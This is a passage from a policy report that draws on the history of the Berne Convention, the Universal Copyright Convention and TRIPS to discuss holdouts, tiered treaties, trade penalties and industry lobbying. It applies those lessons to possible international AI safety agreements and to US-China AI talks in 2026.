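Khan concludes that the United States benefited from piracy, and that a country's choice of copyright regime depends on its level of economic development. The price and profit data end in 1858, before the cheap series of the 1870s and 33 years before the reform, so they show how the trade coped without international copyright but not what happened when it arrived. The study also leaves out the losses of British authors, and Khan regards the effect on the world economy as uncertain.

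A country that stays outside a treaty may be right about its own interests, which is uncomfortable for treaty designers. Appeals to fairness, such as Dickens's, achieved little in the United States until important American businesses stood to gain from reform.

### Protection without membership

Long before the United States joined Berne, American publishers used what lawyers called the back door to Berne to get protection abroad. The convention covered a book by an author from a non-member country if it was first published in a member country, and publishing there on the same day as in the United States was enough. A New York publisher could therefore release a book in Toronto or London at the same time and claim protection in every Berne country. From 1948 the treaty counted publication within thirty days as simultaneous.

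Publishing in Canada to secure Berne rights was cheap but not always reliable. Margaret Mitchell spent years fighting a Dutch publisher over an unauthorized translation of *Gone with the Wind*, and the dispute depended partly on whether Canadian publication had given her those rights.

British and Canadian printers resented that American books were protected in the British Empire without local printing, while British books had to be typeset in America to be protected in the United States. At Britain's request, Berne's members adopted a protocol in 1914. If an outside country failed to protect members' authors adequately, a member could restrict its own protection of works by that country's nationals. The member had to notify the Swiss government, and it could not restrict protection for authors who lived in a member country or take away rights that an author had already acquired.

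Only Canada used the protocol, applying it to American works starting in 1924. Acting alone probably had little appeal, because an American publisher could move its first publication to another member country, which would then get the business. The Brussels conference of 1948 reduced this problem by establishing that if the country of first publication restricts protection for a work, the other members need not give it more protection than that country does.

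The back door weakened the case for American membership by giving publishers much of the benefit without the obligations. An AI agreement could create the same problem. Suppose members accepted any model that had passed a test in a member country. A company based outside could get one model tested through a subsidiary there, sell it in every member country, and keep training more dangerous models at home under no rules. To prevent this, members would have to examine the whole company and act together.

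### An easier treaty, with a penalty for stepping down

By the middle of the twentieth century, the United States was a major exporter of books and films, but its law was still far from Berne's. Copyright lasted 28 years from publication, with one renewal, and an author could lose it by omitting the copyright notice. Instead of waiting for Congress to rewrite the law, governments negotiated a second treaty under UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture. The Universal Copyright Convention of 1952 had the same basic structure as Berne, with national treatment and minimum standards, but it asked for less:

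| | Berne Convention (1948 text) | Universal Copyright Convention (1952) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum term for books | Author's life plus 50 years | Author's life plus 25 years, or 25 years from publication in some countries |
| Formalities for foreign works | None | A notice with the © symbol, the owner's name and the year |
| Translation | Exclusive right, with a reservation open to some members | Exclusive right, but a country could license a translation if none had appeared after seven years |
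| Moral rights | Required | Not required |

The United States was among the first members when the treaty took effect in 1955, and it dropped the manufacturing requirement for books from other member countries.

An easier treaty could also have tempted Berne's members to leave, so the negotiators added a safeguard clause. If a country left Berne after 1 January 1951, works originating there lost Berne protection, and the Universal Convention did not protect them in any Berne country either. An exporter of books would have lost most of its protected foreign markets. Countries that had never belonged to Berne faced no penalty. Where two countries belonged to both treaties, Berne governed works that originated in either.

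The clause made it easy for outside countries to join the lower tier, the Universal Convention, while discouraging Berne members from leaving Berne for it. It worked because most of the important Berne countries joined both treaties. If they had stayed out of the Universal Convention, it would have given the United States few new partners, and they would have had no protection under it to withhold from a country that left Berne.

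### The revolt of 1967

The same penalty soon kept many former colonies in the Berne convention, which their colonial rulers had joined on their behalf. After independence they needed large numbers of textbooks and had little foreign currency to pay for them, but they could not move to the easier treaty without triggering the safeguard clause. At the Stockholm conference of 1967, India and several African states pressed to change Berne itself.

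Developing countries won a protocol that nearly caused the whole revision to fail. It would have let them cut the copyright term to the author's life plus 25 years, license translations and reprints after three years, and permit the use of works for teaching, study and research with payment at local rates. But the concessions applied only to works from countries that accepted them. Britain, a leading supplier of books to these markets, refused, so the concessions did not cover many of the books developing countries wanted.

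Governments repaired the damage in July 1971 by revising both treaties in Paris at the same time. Developing countries could now leave Berne for the Universal Convention without penalty, and both treaties added similar licences for education. A licence to translate became available after three years, or one year for languages not in general use in a developed country. A licence to reprint generally became available after five years, but after three for science and technology and seven for fiction, poetry and music. Licence holders had to pay normal royalties and generally could not export copies.

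The negotiators also linked the two bargains. The revised Berne text could not take effect until France, Spain, Britain and the United States had accepted the revised Universal Convention. The main exporters therefore could not get a Berne text without the Stockholm protocol unless they also accepted the concessions in the Universal Convention. This in effect gave the United States a veto over the revision of Berne, which it had not yet joined. Both revisions took effect in 1974.

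### The Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union joined the Universal Convention in May 1973, as its relations with the United States improved and trade between them grew. It chose the lower tier and the older 1952 text. It lengthened its copyright term from 15 to 25 years after the author's death and gave up its rule that anyone could translate a published work without permission. It did not have to protect foreign works published before it joined.

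A new state agency controlled Soviet authors' contracts abroad, and some Western publishers suspected that Moscow also wanted to seize the copyright in banned manuscripts and sue to stop their publication in the West. Congress responded in the 1976 Copyright Act by refusing to recognize a government's seizure of an individual author's copyright. Russia joined Berne in 1995.

China faced more direct pressure. The People's Republic had no copyright statute until 1990. In 1991 the United States opened an investigation under Section 301, a law that lets it impose trade sanctions for practices it considers unfair, and threatened tariffs on Chinese exports. The two governments settled in January 1992, and China joined Berne that October.

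China's new rules treated foreigners better than Chinese citizens. Foreign software got 50 years of protection without registration, while Chinese software got 25 years, renewable once, and its owners had to register before they could enforce their rights. Berne permits this, but the difference suggests that Beijing changed its law more to satisfy Washington than to help Chinese programmers. Trade pressure produced a settlement, new rules on foreign works and Berne membership within about eighteen months, far faster than argument had persuaded the United States to join. Conduct took longer to change, and Washington threatened sanctions twice more, in 1995 and 1996, because enforcement remained weak.

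Berne now has 181 members, and only 15 UN member states remain outside it. They include Angola, Ethiopia, Iran, Iraq and Myanmar, as well as small island states such as Palau. Iranian publishers can still lawfully sell competing translations of the same foreign novel. Some non-members, such as Papua New Guinea, must apply most of Berne's rules anyway because they belong to the WTO.

### What the United States kept

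By the 1980s the United States had strong reasons to join Berne. American companies were losing sales of films, music and software to pirates abroad, and American negotiators found it awkward to demand better protection while their country stayed out of the main treaty. The United States had also left UNESCO at the end of 1984, which weakened its influence over the Universal Convention. Congress had already adopted a copyright term of the author's life plus 50 years in 1976, so US law needed few further changes.

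Congress then changed as little as it could. It made the copyright notice optional from March 1989 but kept the registration rule for American works. The larger gap between American law and Berne concerned moral rights. Film studios and magazine publishers did not want directors or writers to be able to veto edits, so Congress created no new rights and declared that existing laws, such as those on defamation and unfair competition, already satisfied Berne. Arpad Bogsch, then head of WIPO, supported this reading. A 1990 law added moral rights for works such as paintings, sculptures and exhibition photographs, but only for originals and editions of up to 200 copies.

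Congress also delayed meeting a duty to protect older foreign works that had lost copyright in the United States but were still protected in their home countries. It passed a law restoring most of those copyrights in 1994, after the TRIPS negotiations had made the duty enforceable through trade penalties.

No Berne member formally challenged these choices. Any country can join by depositing a document with WIPO, and nobody has to approve its laws beforehand. The other members had good reason not to complain, since American membership mattered more to them than a strict reading of the moral rights rules.

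Negotiators of an AI agreement would probably also be tempted to admit an important country on easy terms. This was tolerable in copyright because weak moral rights in Hollywood left the main rules against copying intact. AI negotiators would need to know which of their rules they could do without. They might, for example, let each government test its own developers, but exempting a country's most capable models would defeat the purpose of the agreement. They could also require an outside review of a country's laws before admitting it.

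### Why an AI holdout is more dangerous

Unauthorized American reprints cost Dickens royalties, but they did not put anyone in London at risk. A country that develops frontier AI outside a treaty could do harm far beyond its borders, though how much would depend on what it did without the treaty's limits.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten countries build frontier models and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If an agreement cuts each member's risk to 0.2 per cent and all ten join, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. If one country stays out and behaves as before, it is 1 − (0.998⁹ × 0.98), or just under 4 per cent. The holdout nearly doubles the remaining risk, but the agreement among the other nine still removes most of the original risk.

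If the holdout uses the others' caution to race ahead, and skipping tests raises its own risk to 15 per cent, the total risk climbs to between 16 and 17 per cent, almost as high as with no agreement. A partial agreement can therefore be well worth having while the countries outside it are slow or careful, but nearly worthless if one of them is fast and reckless.

The prospect of a race also affects countries inside an agreement. Cheap American reprints never threatened to make Britain abandon copyright, but a government that sees an outsider overtaking its developers may withdraw from an AI agreement or stop enforcing it. One response would be a condition like the one negotiators placed on the revised Berne text in 1971. An AI treaty could take effect only when the United States and China had both ratified it, so that neither had to slow down first. But either country could then block the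 treaty for everyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force thirty years later.

### The United States and China in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has accepted limits on frontier models, although China speaks more warmly of cooperation. On 24 September, before a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He named the US Department of Justice as the guardrail.

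The summit nevertheless produced an agreement to talk. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

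The dialogue could eventually support common standards. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The aim is modest, but shared testing methods would help governments agree on the standard a model must pass.

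Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi's remarks do not fit well with Trump's claim that China wanted to leave things as they were. Trump himself opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

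But the same day, Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, by Trump's account, the leaders did not discuss what "minimum" meant. Without a definition, the remark commits neither country to anything.

The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Days earlier, the administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20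 summit in Miami.

American publishers once opposed copyright because they profited from reprinting. The American government is now reluctant to accept common AI rules for a similar reason: it believes that its companies are ahead and could lose their lead under such rules. Khan's account of copyright suggests that this position may change when the country's interests do, perhaps after a serious accident or if China catches up. The United States took 103 years to go from observing Berne to joining it, and AI is developing too fast for a delay that long.

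### A lower tier for AI, or a rival bloc

China has meanwhile begun to build its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The organization's broad stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

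In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), legal scholar Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University proposes an organization that would go well beyond the aims announced in Shanghai. It would start with a framework convention and add protocols later, so that countries could accept general duties first and stricter ones as agreement grew. The organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI, monitor compliance and have a facility for evaluating frontier models. Military AI would need separate treaties. A fund for technology transfer and a shared pool of computing power would help poorer members.

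An offer of technology could matter as much as the safety rules when countries decide whether to join an AI agreement. The Berne Convention's 1967 crisis came from countries that had to protect copyright but saw few of its benefits. Governments without a frontier AI developer may likewise see a safety agreement as a set of obligations that protects other countries' lead, and prefer an organization that promises them computing power.

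Judging by the Universal Copyright Convention, a useful lower tier would need real duties and many members in common with the upper tier. The Convention's duties were of the same kind as Berne's, but lighter. For AI, these could be incident reports and published safety frameworks, with mandatory testing reserved for the upper tier. Many countries also belonged to both the Convention and Berne. By contrast, none of the five founding members named above appears on the lists of Paris Call signatories that the Canadian and Dutch governments published in November. The two groups have different sponsors, and neither includes the United States.

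AI agreements would also need a safeguard clause. Under one version, a country that left the stricter agreement for the easier one would lose its former partners' recognition of its test results. That penalty would be possible only if the partners already recognized one another's tests, and so far they have no arrangement to do so.

So far, the Shanghai organization looks more like the start of a separate bloc than a lower tier, though its founding agreement does not make that outcome inevitable. António Guterres attended the signing, and the framework he wants UN members to develop within a year could set light duties common to both groups. For the most capable models, the US–China channel may matter more than any of these bodies, because the leading developers are in those two countries. If the two governments agreed on what counts as a serious incident and a deadline for reporting one,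 the channel would have its first real minimum standard.

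## How copyright was tied to trade in the TRIPS Agreement

Berne membership committed a country to protecting foreign authors, but the other members had almost no way to enforce that commitment. Article 33 of the convention lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. Any country can opt out of the article when it joins, and no member has ever brought a case under it. Abbott (2025) writes in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World* that WIPO's treaties in general rely on an option to go to the court that no country has used.

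Berne also had few rules on enforcement inside each country. A government could copy every minimum standard into its own law and still have courts that took ten years to decide a foreign publisher's case, or fines so small that a pirate could pay them from a week's revenue.

By the early 1980s, cassette recorders, video recorders and personal computers had made copying cheap. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, a coalition of American publishers, film studios, record companies and software makers, estimated in 1985 that its members were losing about $1.3 billion a year in ten countries. The estimate came from companies that wanted action, and many people who bought cheap pirated cassettes would never have paid full price. But politicians in Washington were receptive to the complaint, as a strong dollar had already made them anxious about American exports.

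A remedy was unlikely to come from WIPO, where developing countries were in the majority and many of them wanted weaker rules. A conference to revise the Paris Convention, the 1883 treaty on patents and trademarks, met several times from 1980 and ended in deadlock. According to legalanthology.ch's *The TRIPS Negotiations*, repeated failures to revise the Paris and Berne conventions led governments to take up intellectual property in the trade talks instead.

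### The companies behind the demand

In March 1986 the heads of Pfizer and IBM helped found the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of about a dozen large American companies that also included Merck, DuPont and General Electric. Pfizer wanted patents on medicines and IBM wanted copyright in software, but both stood to gain from an agreement that other countries would find costly to break. The committee sought such an agreement in the round of trade talks that governments were about to launch.

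The committee needed allies because European and Japanese governments were less sure what they wanted. It worked with the main business federations in Europe and Japan, UNICE and Keidanren, and in June 1988 the three groups published a joint framework for an agreement. *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015) collects accounts by officials who took part in the negotiations. One of them, Thomas Cottier of Switzerland, recalls that some of the framework's wording went into governments' formal proposals. Catherine Field, a lawyer on the American delegation, notes that the companies had assumed the result would be a code, which in trade talks meant an agreement that bound only the countries that chose to sign it. The companies eventually got much more than they had expected.

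Governments heard mainly from companies and less from groups defending developing countries' interests. Cottier says that these groups, apart from those representing makers of generic medicines, were not yet fully organized, and that they took no part in setting Swiss aims. In hindsight, he thinks more influence from them would have produced a better balance. Governments also got limited information from companies. Swiss firms would not describe their problems abroad in detail, because competitors in the same trade association might have used the information.

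### Section 301 and Special 301

While the companies organized, the United States was already using access to its market as leverage under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. A 1984 amendment made inadequate protection of intellectual property an explicit ground for action under that law. Congress also made adequate protection a criterion for tariff preferences, the reduced duties that the United States offers to developing countries.

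South Korea was an early target. It had joined no general copyright treaty, so Korean publishers could lawfully reprint American textbooks. The United States, which bought more than a third of Korea's exports, opened a Section 301 investigation in November 1985. The two governments settled in July 1986. That December, Korea passed a new copyright law that lengthened the term from the author's life plus 30 years to life plus 50, and in 1987 it joined the Universal Copyright Convention.

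The settlement caused a new dispute. Korea had promised American copyright owners some protection for older works that it did not offer to Europeans, and the European Community responded by suspending Korea's tariff preferences from the start of 1988. Bilateral pressure had improved protection only for the country that applied it, which was a practical argument for a most-favoured-nation rule.

In 1988 Congress added Special 301, which requires the US Trade Representative to review other countries' intellectual property protection every year. The office places countries on a watch list or, for more serious concerns, a priority watch list. It labels the worst cases "priority foreign countries", a designation that normally leads to a Section 301 investigation and possible sanctions. Being on either list carries no penalty in itself, but a listed government knows that one may follow, and its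 exporters who depend on the American market have a reason to press it for a settlement.

A. V. Ganesan, India's chief negotiator for most of 1989 to 1993, describes that effect in Watal and Taubman's collection. India was on the priority watch list from 1989 and was a priority foreign country from 1991 to 1994, mainly because it did not grant patents on medicines. Indian clothing exporters feared sanctions and asked why they should suffer for a dispute that did not involve them. The United States did impose sanctions on Brazil, also over medicine patents. In October 1988 it put tariffs of 100 per cent on Brazilian goods worth about $39 million a year, and it lifted them in 1990 after a new government promised a patent law.

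### From WIPO to the trade talks

The trade talks took place under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 agreement through which governments had lowered tariffs in successive rounds. Adrian Otten, the GATT official who served as secretary to the TRIPS negotiators, describes the move to the GATT in Watal and Taubman's collection. The United States first proposed a code against counterfeit goods in 1978, but only the European Community supported it. In 1985, a group of experts reported that counterfeiting was a growing problem and that there was a case for international action, but they could not agree that the GATT was the right place for it.

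Ministers launched the next round of trade talks in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986. Their mandate on intellectual property clearly covered trade in counterfeit goods. It also allowed negotiators to "elaborate as appropriate new rules and disciplines", and they spent more than two years arguing about what that meant. The United States wanted minimum standards for copyright and patents, along with duties to enforce them. Many developing countries replied that such standards belonged in WIPO. Even the European Community did not fully support the American position until mid-1988.

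The deadlock broke in April 1989, when developing countries agreed to negotiate on standards, enforcement and disputes. In return, ministers left open whether the result would be part of the GATT, promised to consider each country's development aims, and stressed the importance of settling disputes multilaterally. The last point appealed to almost everyone except the United States because it offered a way to restrain Section 301.

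India's change of position was controversial at home. One newspaper columnist called the day of the agreement a "Black Wednesday" and demanded that the delegation's leader be dismissed. Ganesan gives three reasons for the change and puts American pressure first. The other two are that India had begun to open its economy and that its diplomats could see other developing countries preparing to concede.

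In 1990, fourteen developing countries, including Brazil, China and India, proposed an agreement in two parts. The GATT would deal with counterfeit and pirated goods, and another organization would deal with intellectual property standards. The chair, Lars Anell of Sweden, combined this text with the richer countries' proposals in a single draft that showed every disagreement in square brackets. His group produced six versions of the draft between June and November. About 25 important questions were still unresolved when ministers met in Brussels that December. The meeting collapsed over agriculture, and Argentina's minister burst into the room where the TRIPS negotiators were working and stopped their discussions too.

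A year later Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT, issued a complete draft of the round's agreements. Its text on intellectual property became TRIPS with only two changes. Governments signed the package in Marrakesh in April 1994, and it took effect on 1 January 1995.

### All the agreements or none

Earlier trade rounds had produced codes that countries could accept or decline one by one. The Uruguay Round ended in a single undertaking, which meant a country had to accept all the main agreements to join the new World Trade Organization. *Revisiting the TRIPS negotiations* (Taubman and Watal, 2015) describes TRIPS as an integral part of the single undertaking.

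In 1994, countries had to accept TRIPS or risk losing access to the American, European and Japanese markets. The WTO came with a new version of the GATT, legally separate from the 1947 agreement, and the major economies were leaving the old one. Otten confirms that a government outside the WTO would have lost its existing trade rights.

The package also included things developing countries wanted. Rich countries had used quotas to limit clothing and textile imports for decades, and they agreed to remove the quotas by 2005. Agriculture, which had largely escaped trade rules, came under them. New rules also restricted emergency barriers to imports. Otten says it was no accident that the textile quotas and the longest TRIPS transition for developing countries were due to end in the same year.

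However, the timing favoured countries that imported clothing. The textile agreement let them choose which products to free first, and they could leave 49 per cent of the trade, by 1990 volume, until the agreement's last day. Developing countries had to meet most TRIPS duties, including those on copyright, from 2000.

### What TRIPS added to Berne

TRIPS incorporated most of the Berne Convention. Article 9.1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017) requires members to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of Berne and its appendix for developing countries. Negotiators therefore did not have to reopen a century of compromises on authors' rights and could concentrate on what Berne lacked.

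TRIPS also added some copyright standards. It protects computer programs as literary works, which settled an argument about whether software belonged under copyright. It gives owners of software and, in some cases, films the right to control commercial rental. It extends the three-step test from copying to copyright owners' other exclusive rights.

The TRIPS article that incorporates the Berne Convention makes one large exception, Article 6bis, which contains moral rights. Berne's members had never challenged the weak American version of these rights, but under TRIPS a challenge could have led to trade penalties. Otten recalls that the chair dealt with moral rights and most of the other difficult copyright questions by leaving them out.

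The most-favoured-nation rule in Article 4 prohibits the kind of special treatment Korea had given American owners. One exception covers Berne's comparison of terms, which would otherwise break the rule because it gives authors from different countries different periods of protection.

Twenty-one articles deal with enforcement inside each country. Courts must have the power to order an infringer to stop, to award damages and to have pirated goods destroyed. They must be able to act before hearing the other side if evidence might disappear. Customs officers must have a procedure for holding suspected pirated copies at the border. Countries must also provide criminal penalties for deliberate copyright piracy on a commercial scale. Cottier regards such rules as entirely new to international law.

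The enforcement rules also protect defendants. Before ordering a seizure, a court can require the copyright owner to deposit money, and it can make the owner pay compensation if the seizure turns out to be wrong. Customs must normally release detained goods after ten working days, or twenty if the period is extended, unless the owner has started proceedings or obtained an order to keep holding them.

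Many of these articles require a country to give judges a power without requiring the judges to use it in any particular case. Under Article 41.5, no country has to create special courts or favour intellectual property over other areas of law when it distributes resources. These limits made the rules acceptable to countries with poor or overloaded courts, but they also left room for weak enforcement. An AI agreement could face the same problem if it required countries to give regulators the power to stop a dangerous model but did not require them to provide the staff to recognize one.

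Finally, TRIPS made the duties binding between governments. Members must publish their laws, report them to a TRIPS Council and answer written questions about them. A member that believes another has broken the rules can bring a case through the WTO, which can authorize trade retaliation if the losing country does not comply. Retaliation can extend to a different area of trade, known as cross-retaliation, so a country that tolerates film piracy could face tariffs on its shirt exports.

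### Time, help and medicines

TRIPS sets the same minimum standards for rich and poor countries, but lets poor countries start applying them later. UNCTAD's *Transitional Periods* presents these delays as an important part of the special treatment developing countries receive in the WTO.

| Countries | Date for applying most of TRIPS | Further delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developed | 1 January 1996 | None |
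| Developing, and some former planned economies | 1 January 2000 | For developing countries, until 2005 for patents on products they had not previously covered, such as medicines |
| Least developed | 1 January 2006, now 1 July 2034 | Until 1 January 2033 under a separate decision on medicines |

National treatment and the most-favoured-nation rule applied to every group from 1996. Countries using the transition in the second row could not weaken their laws during it. Piragibe dos Santos Tarragô, Brazil's negotiator, points out in Watal and Taubman's collection that countries using the delay for medicine patents still had to accept patent applications from 1995, and in some cases had to give the applicant exclusive marketing rights before they granted a patent.

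The TRIPS Council has extended the general deadline for least-developed countries to comply with TRIPS three times, in 2005, 2013 and 2021. Under Article 66, the council "shall" grant an extension when one of these countries justifies its request, so richer members have little basis for refusing. A country loses the exemption when the UN no longer classes it as least developed. The exemption does not cancel duties under other treaties. Bangladesh, for example, joined Berne in 1999 and from then on had to give foreign authors Berne's minimum rights, even while TRIPS did not require it to.

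The agreement guaranteed poor countries extra years to comply. Richer countries also promised them technical and financial help during that time with drafting laws, setting up offices and training staff, but Article 67 sets no amounts and makes the help depend on "mutually agreed terms". Their promise to encourage companies to transfer technology to the least-developed countries is equally vague.

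The most important later concession concerned patents. During the AIDS crisis of the late 1990s, developing countries feared TRIPS would stop them from getting cheap versions of patented drugs. In November 2001, WTO ministers meeting in Doha, Qatar, declared that the agreement should not prevent members from protecting public health. The Doha Declaration confirmed that each country could decide when to issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone else make a patented product without the owner's consent.

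This did not help countries that had no factories to make the drugs, because TRIPS required production under such licences to be mainly for the domestic market. A 2003 waiver allowed exports to those countries and became a permanent amendment in January 2017. The procedure is cumbersome, and governments have rarely used it. In the best-known case, a Canadian company sent HIV drugs to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009.

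In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) use the argument that public health matters more than patents as an example of how countries in the global South can influence international rules. They ask what would happen if the same countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development. Those countries might then resist safety limits on the grounds that the limits kept them poor. It took nearly seven years to get the Doha declaration and more than fifteen after that for the amendment to take effect, which suggests that negotiators would do better to settle such exceptions at the start than to wait for a crisis.

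### An exchange or coercion

Defenders of TRIPS see it as an exchange in which each side made concessions on some subjects to gain on others. Field argues that every participant needs to get something from the package, and lists better access for textiles and agriculture among the gains from this negotiation. Otten adds that many developing countries were already moving towards open markets and had their own reasons to want foreign investment. They also won a text that recognizes their development aims, and they expected better terms from a joint negotiation than from negotiating with the United States alone.

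Critics see TRIPS as coercive, and some of the best evidence comes from the negotiators themselves. Ganesan does not dispute that American pressure was the main reason India changed its position. Tarragô writes that Brazil was never entirely convinced that higher standards would help its economy, and accepted them in exchange for a stronger trading system and some gains for its exports. Abbott calls the result a compromise between countries that wanted strong protection and countries that resisted larger payments to foreign owners. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati objected that an agreement to collect such payments did not belong in an organization meant to make trade freer.

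The two readings measure the deal from different starting points. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's position before the talks was worth 10. Joining the WTO with TRIPS is worth 8, and staying out after the major economies have left the old GATT is worth 5. The country gains 3 by joining rather than staying out, so it makes sense to join, but it is still 2 worse off than before the talks. Its signature shows only that it preferred joining to staying out, and can't settle whether it would have chosen the deal over its original position.

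The package probably left some countries better off than before, especially those with large clothing or farm exports. Others lost by accepting it but would have lost more by refusing. India and Brazil were partly in both positions, and their own economic reforms in the early 1990s make it harder to tell how much they were pressured and how much they had changed their minds. The motive matters because a government that joined mainly to avoid a penalty has little reason to do more than the minimum afterwards.

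### How a trade penalty can protect copyright

Under trade linkage, a country that breaks a rule in one area loses something it values in another. The model below is this report's own illustration and leaves out much of the politics.

A country gains *g* a year by breaking a copyright rule, for instance because its publishers and broadcasters pay no royalties abroad. The other members detect and prove the breach with probability *p*. If they do, a trade penalty begins after *L* years and costs the country *c* a year. The country values a gain or loss next year at *δ* times the same amount today, where *δ* is below 1.

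If the breach and the penalty both continue indefinitely, the breach is worth *g*/(1 − *δ*) in today's terms, and the expected penalty costs *p*·*δ*ᴸ·*c*/(1 − *δ*). Dividing out the common term, compliance pays when

*g* ≤ *p*·*δ*ᴸ·*c*.

If unpaid royalties save the country $100 million a year and tariffs on its clothing would cost it $300 million, then *g* is 1 and *c* is 3, in units of $100 million. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, a delay of three years and a discount factor of 0.9, the right side is 0.9 × 0.9³ × 3, or about 1.97. This is nearly twice *g*, so the country is better off complying.

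Following the rule would still be the better choice if the chance of detection fell to 50 per cent, but not if it fell to 45 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the delay could rise to nine years before breaking the rule became the better choice. Under the Berne Convention alone, *c* was close to zero, so a country that profited from piracy had no material reason to stop.

The inequality compares permanent compliance with permanent breach. But a government could instead break the rule for three years and comply just before the penalty began. In the example, it would keep gains worth about 2.7 in today's terms, or $270 million, and face no penalty. A penalty that applies only to the future, however large, cannot deter this strategy. This weakness did not ruin TRIPS because copyright owners can survive a few years of lost royalties.

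Much of the effect comes from politics inside the country, which the model leaves out because it treats the country as a single decision-maker. Abbott explains that companies liked the trade forum because developing countries would hesitate to break their promises if doing so might hurt their exporters of farm goods and raw materials. The penalty gave those exporters, who had no stake in copyright, a reason to oppose piracy. India's clothing exporters had reacted this way to Section 301 before TRIPS existed.

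In a 2016 survey of issue linkage theory, the economist Giovanni Maggi distinguishes between linking subjects in negotiation, using penalties to make countries join, and using penalties to make members comply. TRIPS involved all three. Governments traded concessions on copyright for concessions on textiles, countries that refused the package risked their trading rights, and members that broke the rules could face tariffs. The model above covers only the penalties for members that break the rules.

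The theory also explains when linked enforcement helps. Suppose a country would gain 2 by cheating on a trade agreement but lose 5 in future cooperation, and would gain 3 by cheating on a copyright agreement but lose 1. On its own, the trade agreement would hold and the copyright agreement would fail. If breaking either one ends both, a country that cheats will cheat on both, gaining 5 and losing 6. Both agreements then survive, because the trade agreement's surplus of 3 covers the copyright agreement's shortfall of 2. But if cheating on copyright gained 5, the total gain would be 7 and both agreements would fail. TRIPS limits this danger because one breach does not end the whole trading relationship, and a country that wins a complaint may suspend trade benefits only up to the value of the harm.

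Sisto and van der Marel (2025) write in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs* that trade theory generally suggests only legally binding provisions should increase trade. They tested this on 537 AI-related provisions in 137 trade agreements. About 40 per cent of the provisions were non-binding. In sectors that use AI heavily, greater use of binding provisions was associated with about 13 per cent more trade, and greater use of non-binding provisions with about 12 per cent more.

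An AI safety agreement may still need penalties despite this finding. The study covers provisions on subjects such as customs duties, data flows and technical standards, and it measures trade rather than compliance. When two countries adopt compatible data standards, both usually gain by keeping to them. Belgium had no such reason to stop reprinting French novels, and a government that believes safety tests are slowing its developers is similarly tempted to cheat.

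### Who would lobby for AI rules

The companies behind TRIPS, including Pfizer and IBM, wanted rules that would restrain foreign imitators and bring in royalties. Rules on frontier AI would mainly restrain the companies that develop it, and nobody would pay them for complying. An AI developer might prefer a rule that binds everyone to one that binds it alone, but still prefer no rule to either. So it is not obvious who would push for AI rules as these companies pushed for TRIPS.

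The companies' response to AI rules in 2025 and 2026 was mixed. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature passed it. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic in signing the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the EU to delay important parts of the Act for two years.

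OpenAI has supported common limits while trying to reduce the number of separate laws it must follow. In August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That month its president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. In November 2026 Brockman and Sam Altman called for limits on superintelligence. Someone can consistently want one international limit and dislike fifty state laws. But supporting a future agreement requires little of a company, while a state law can impose duties within months.

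Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 does not show that a company would support a rule that forced it to delay a profitable model, because the law largely requires what Anthropic already did, such as publishing a safety framework. This is a better reason for caution than sceptics' suspicion that companies ask for regulation to burden smaller rivals. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, but SB 53 is weak evidence for it because the law's main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

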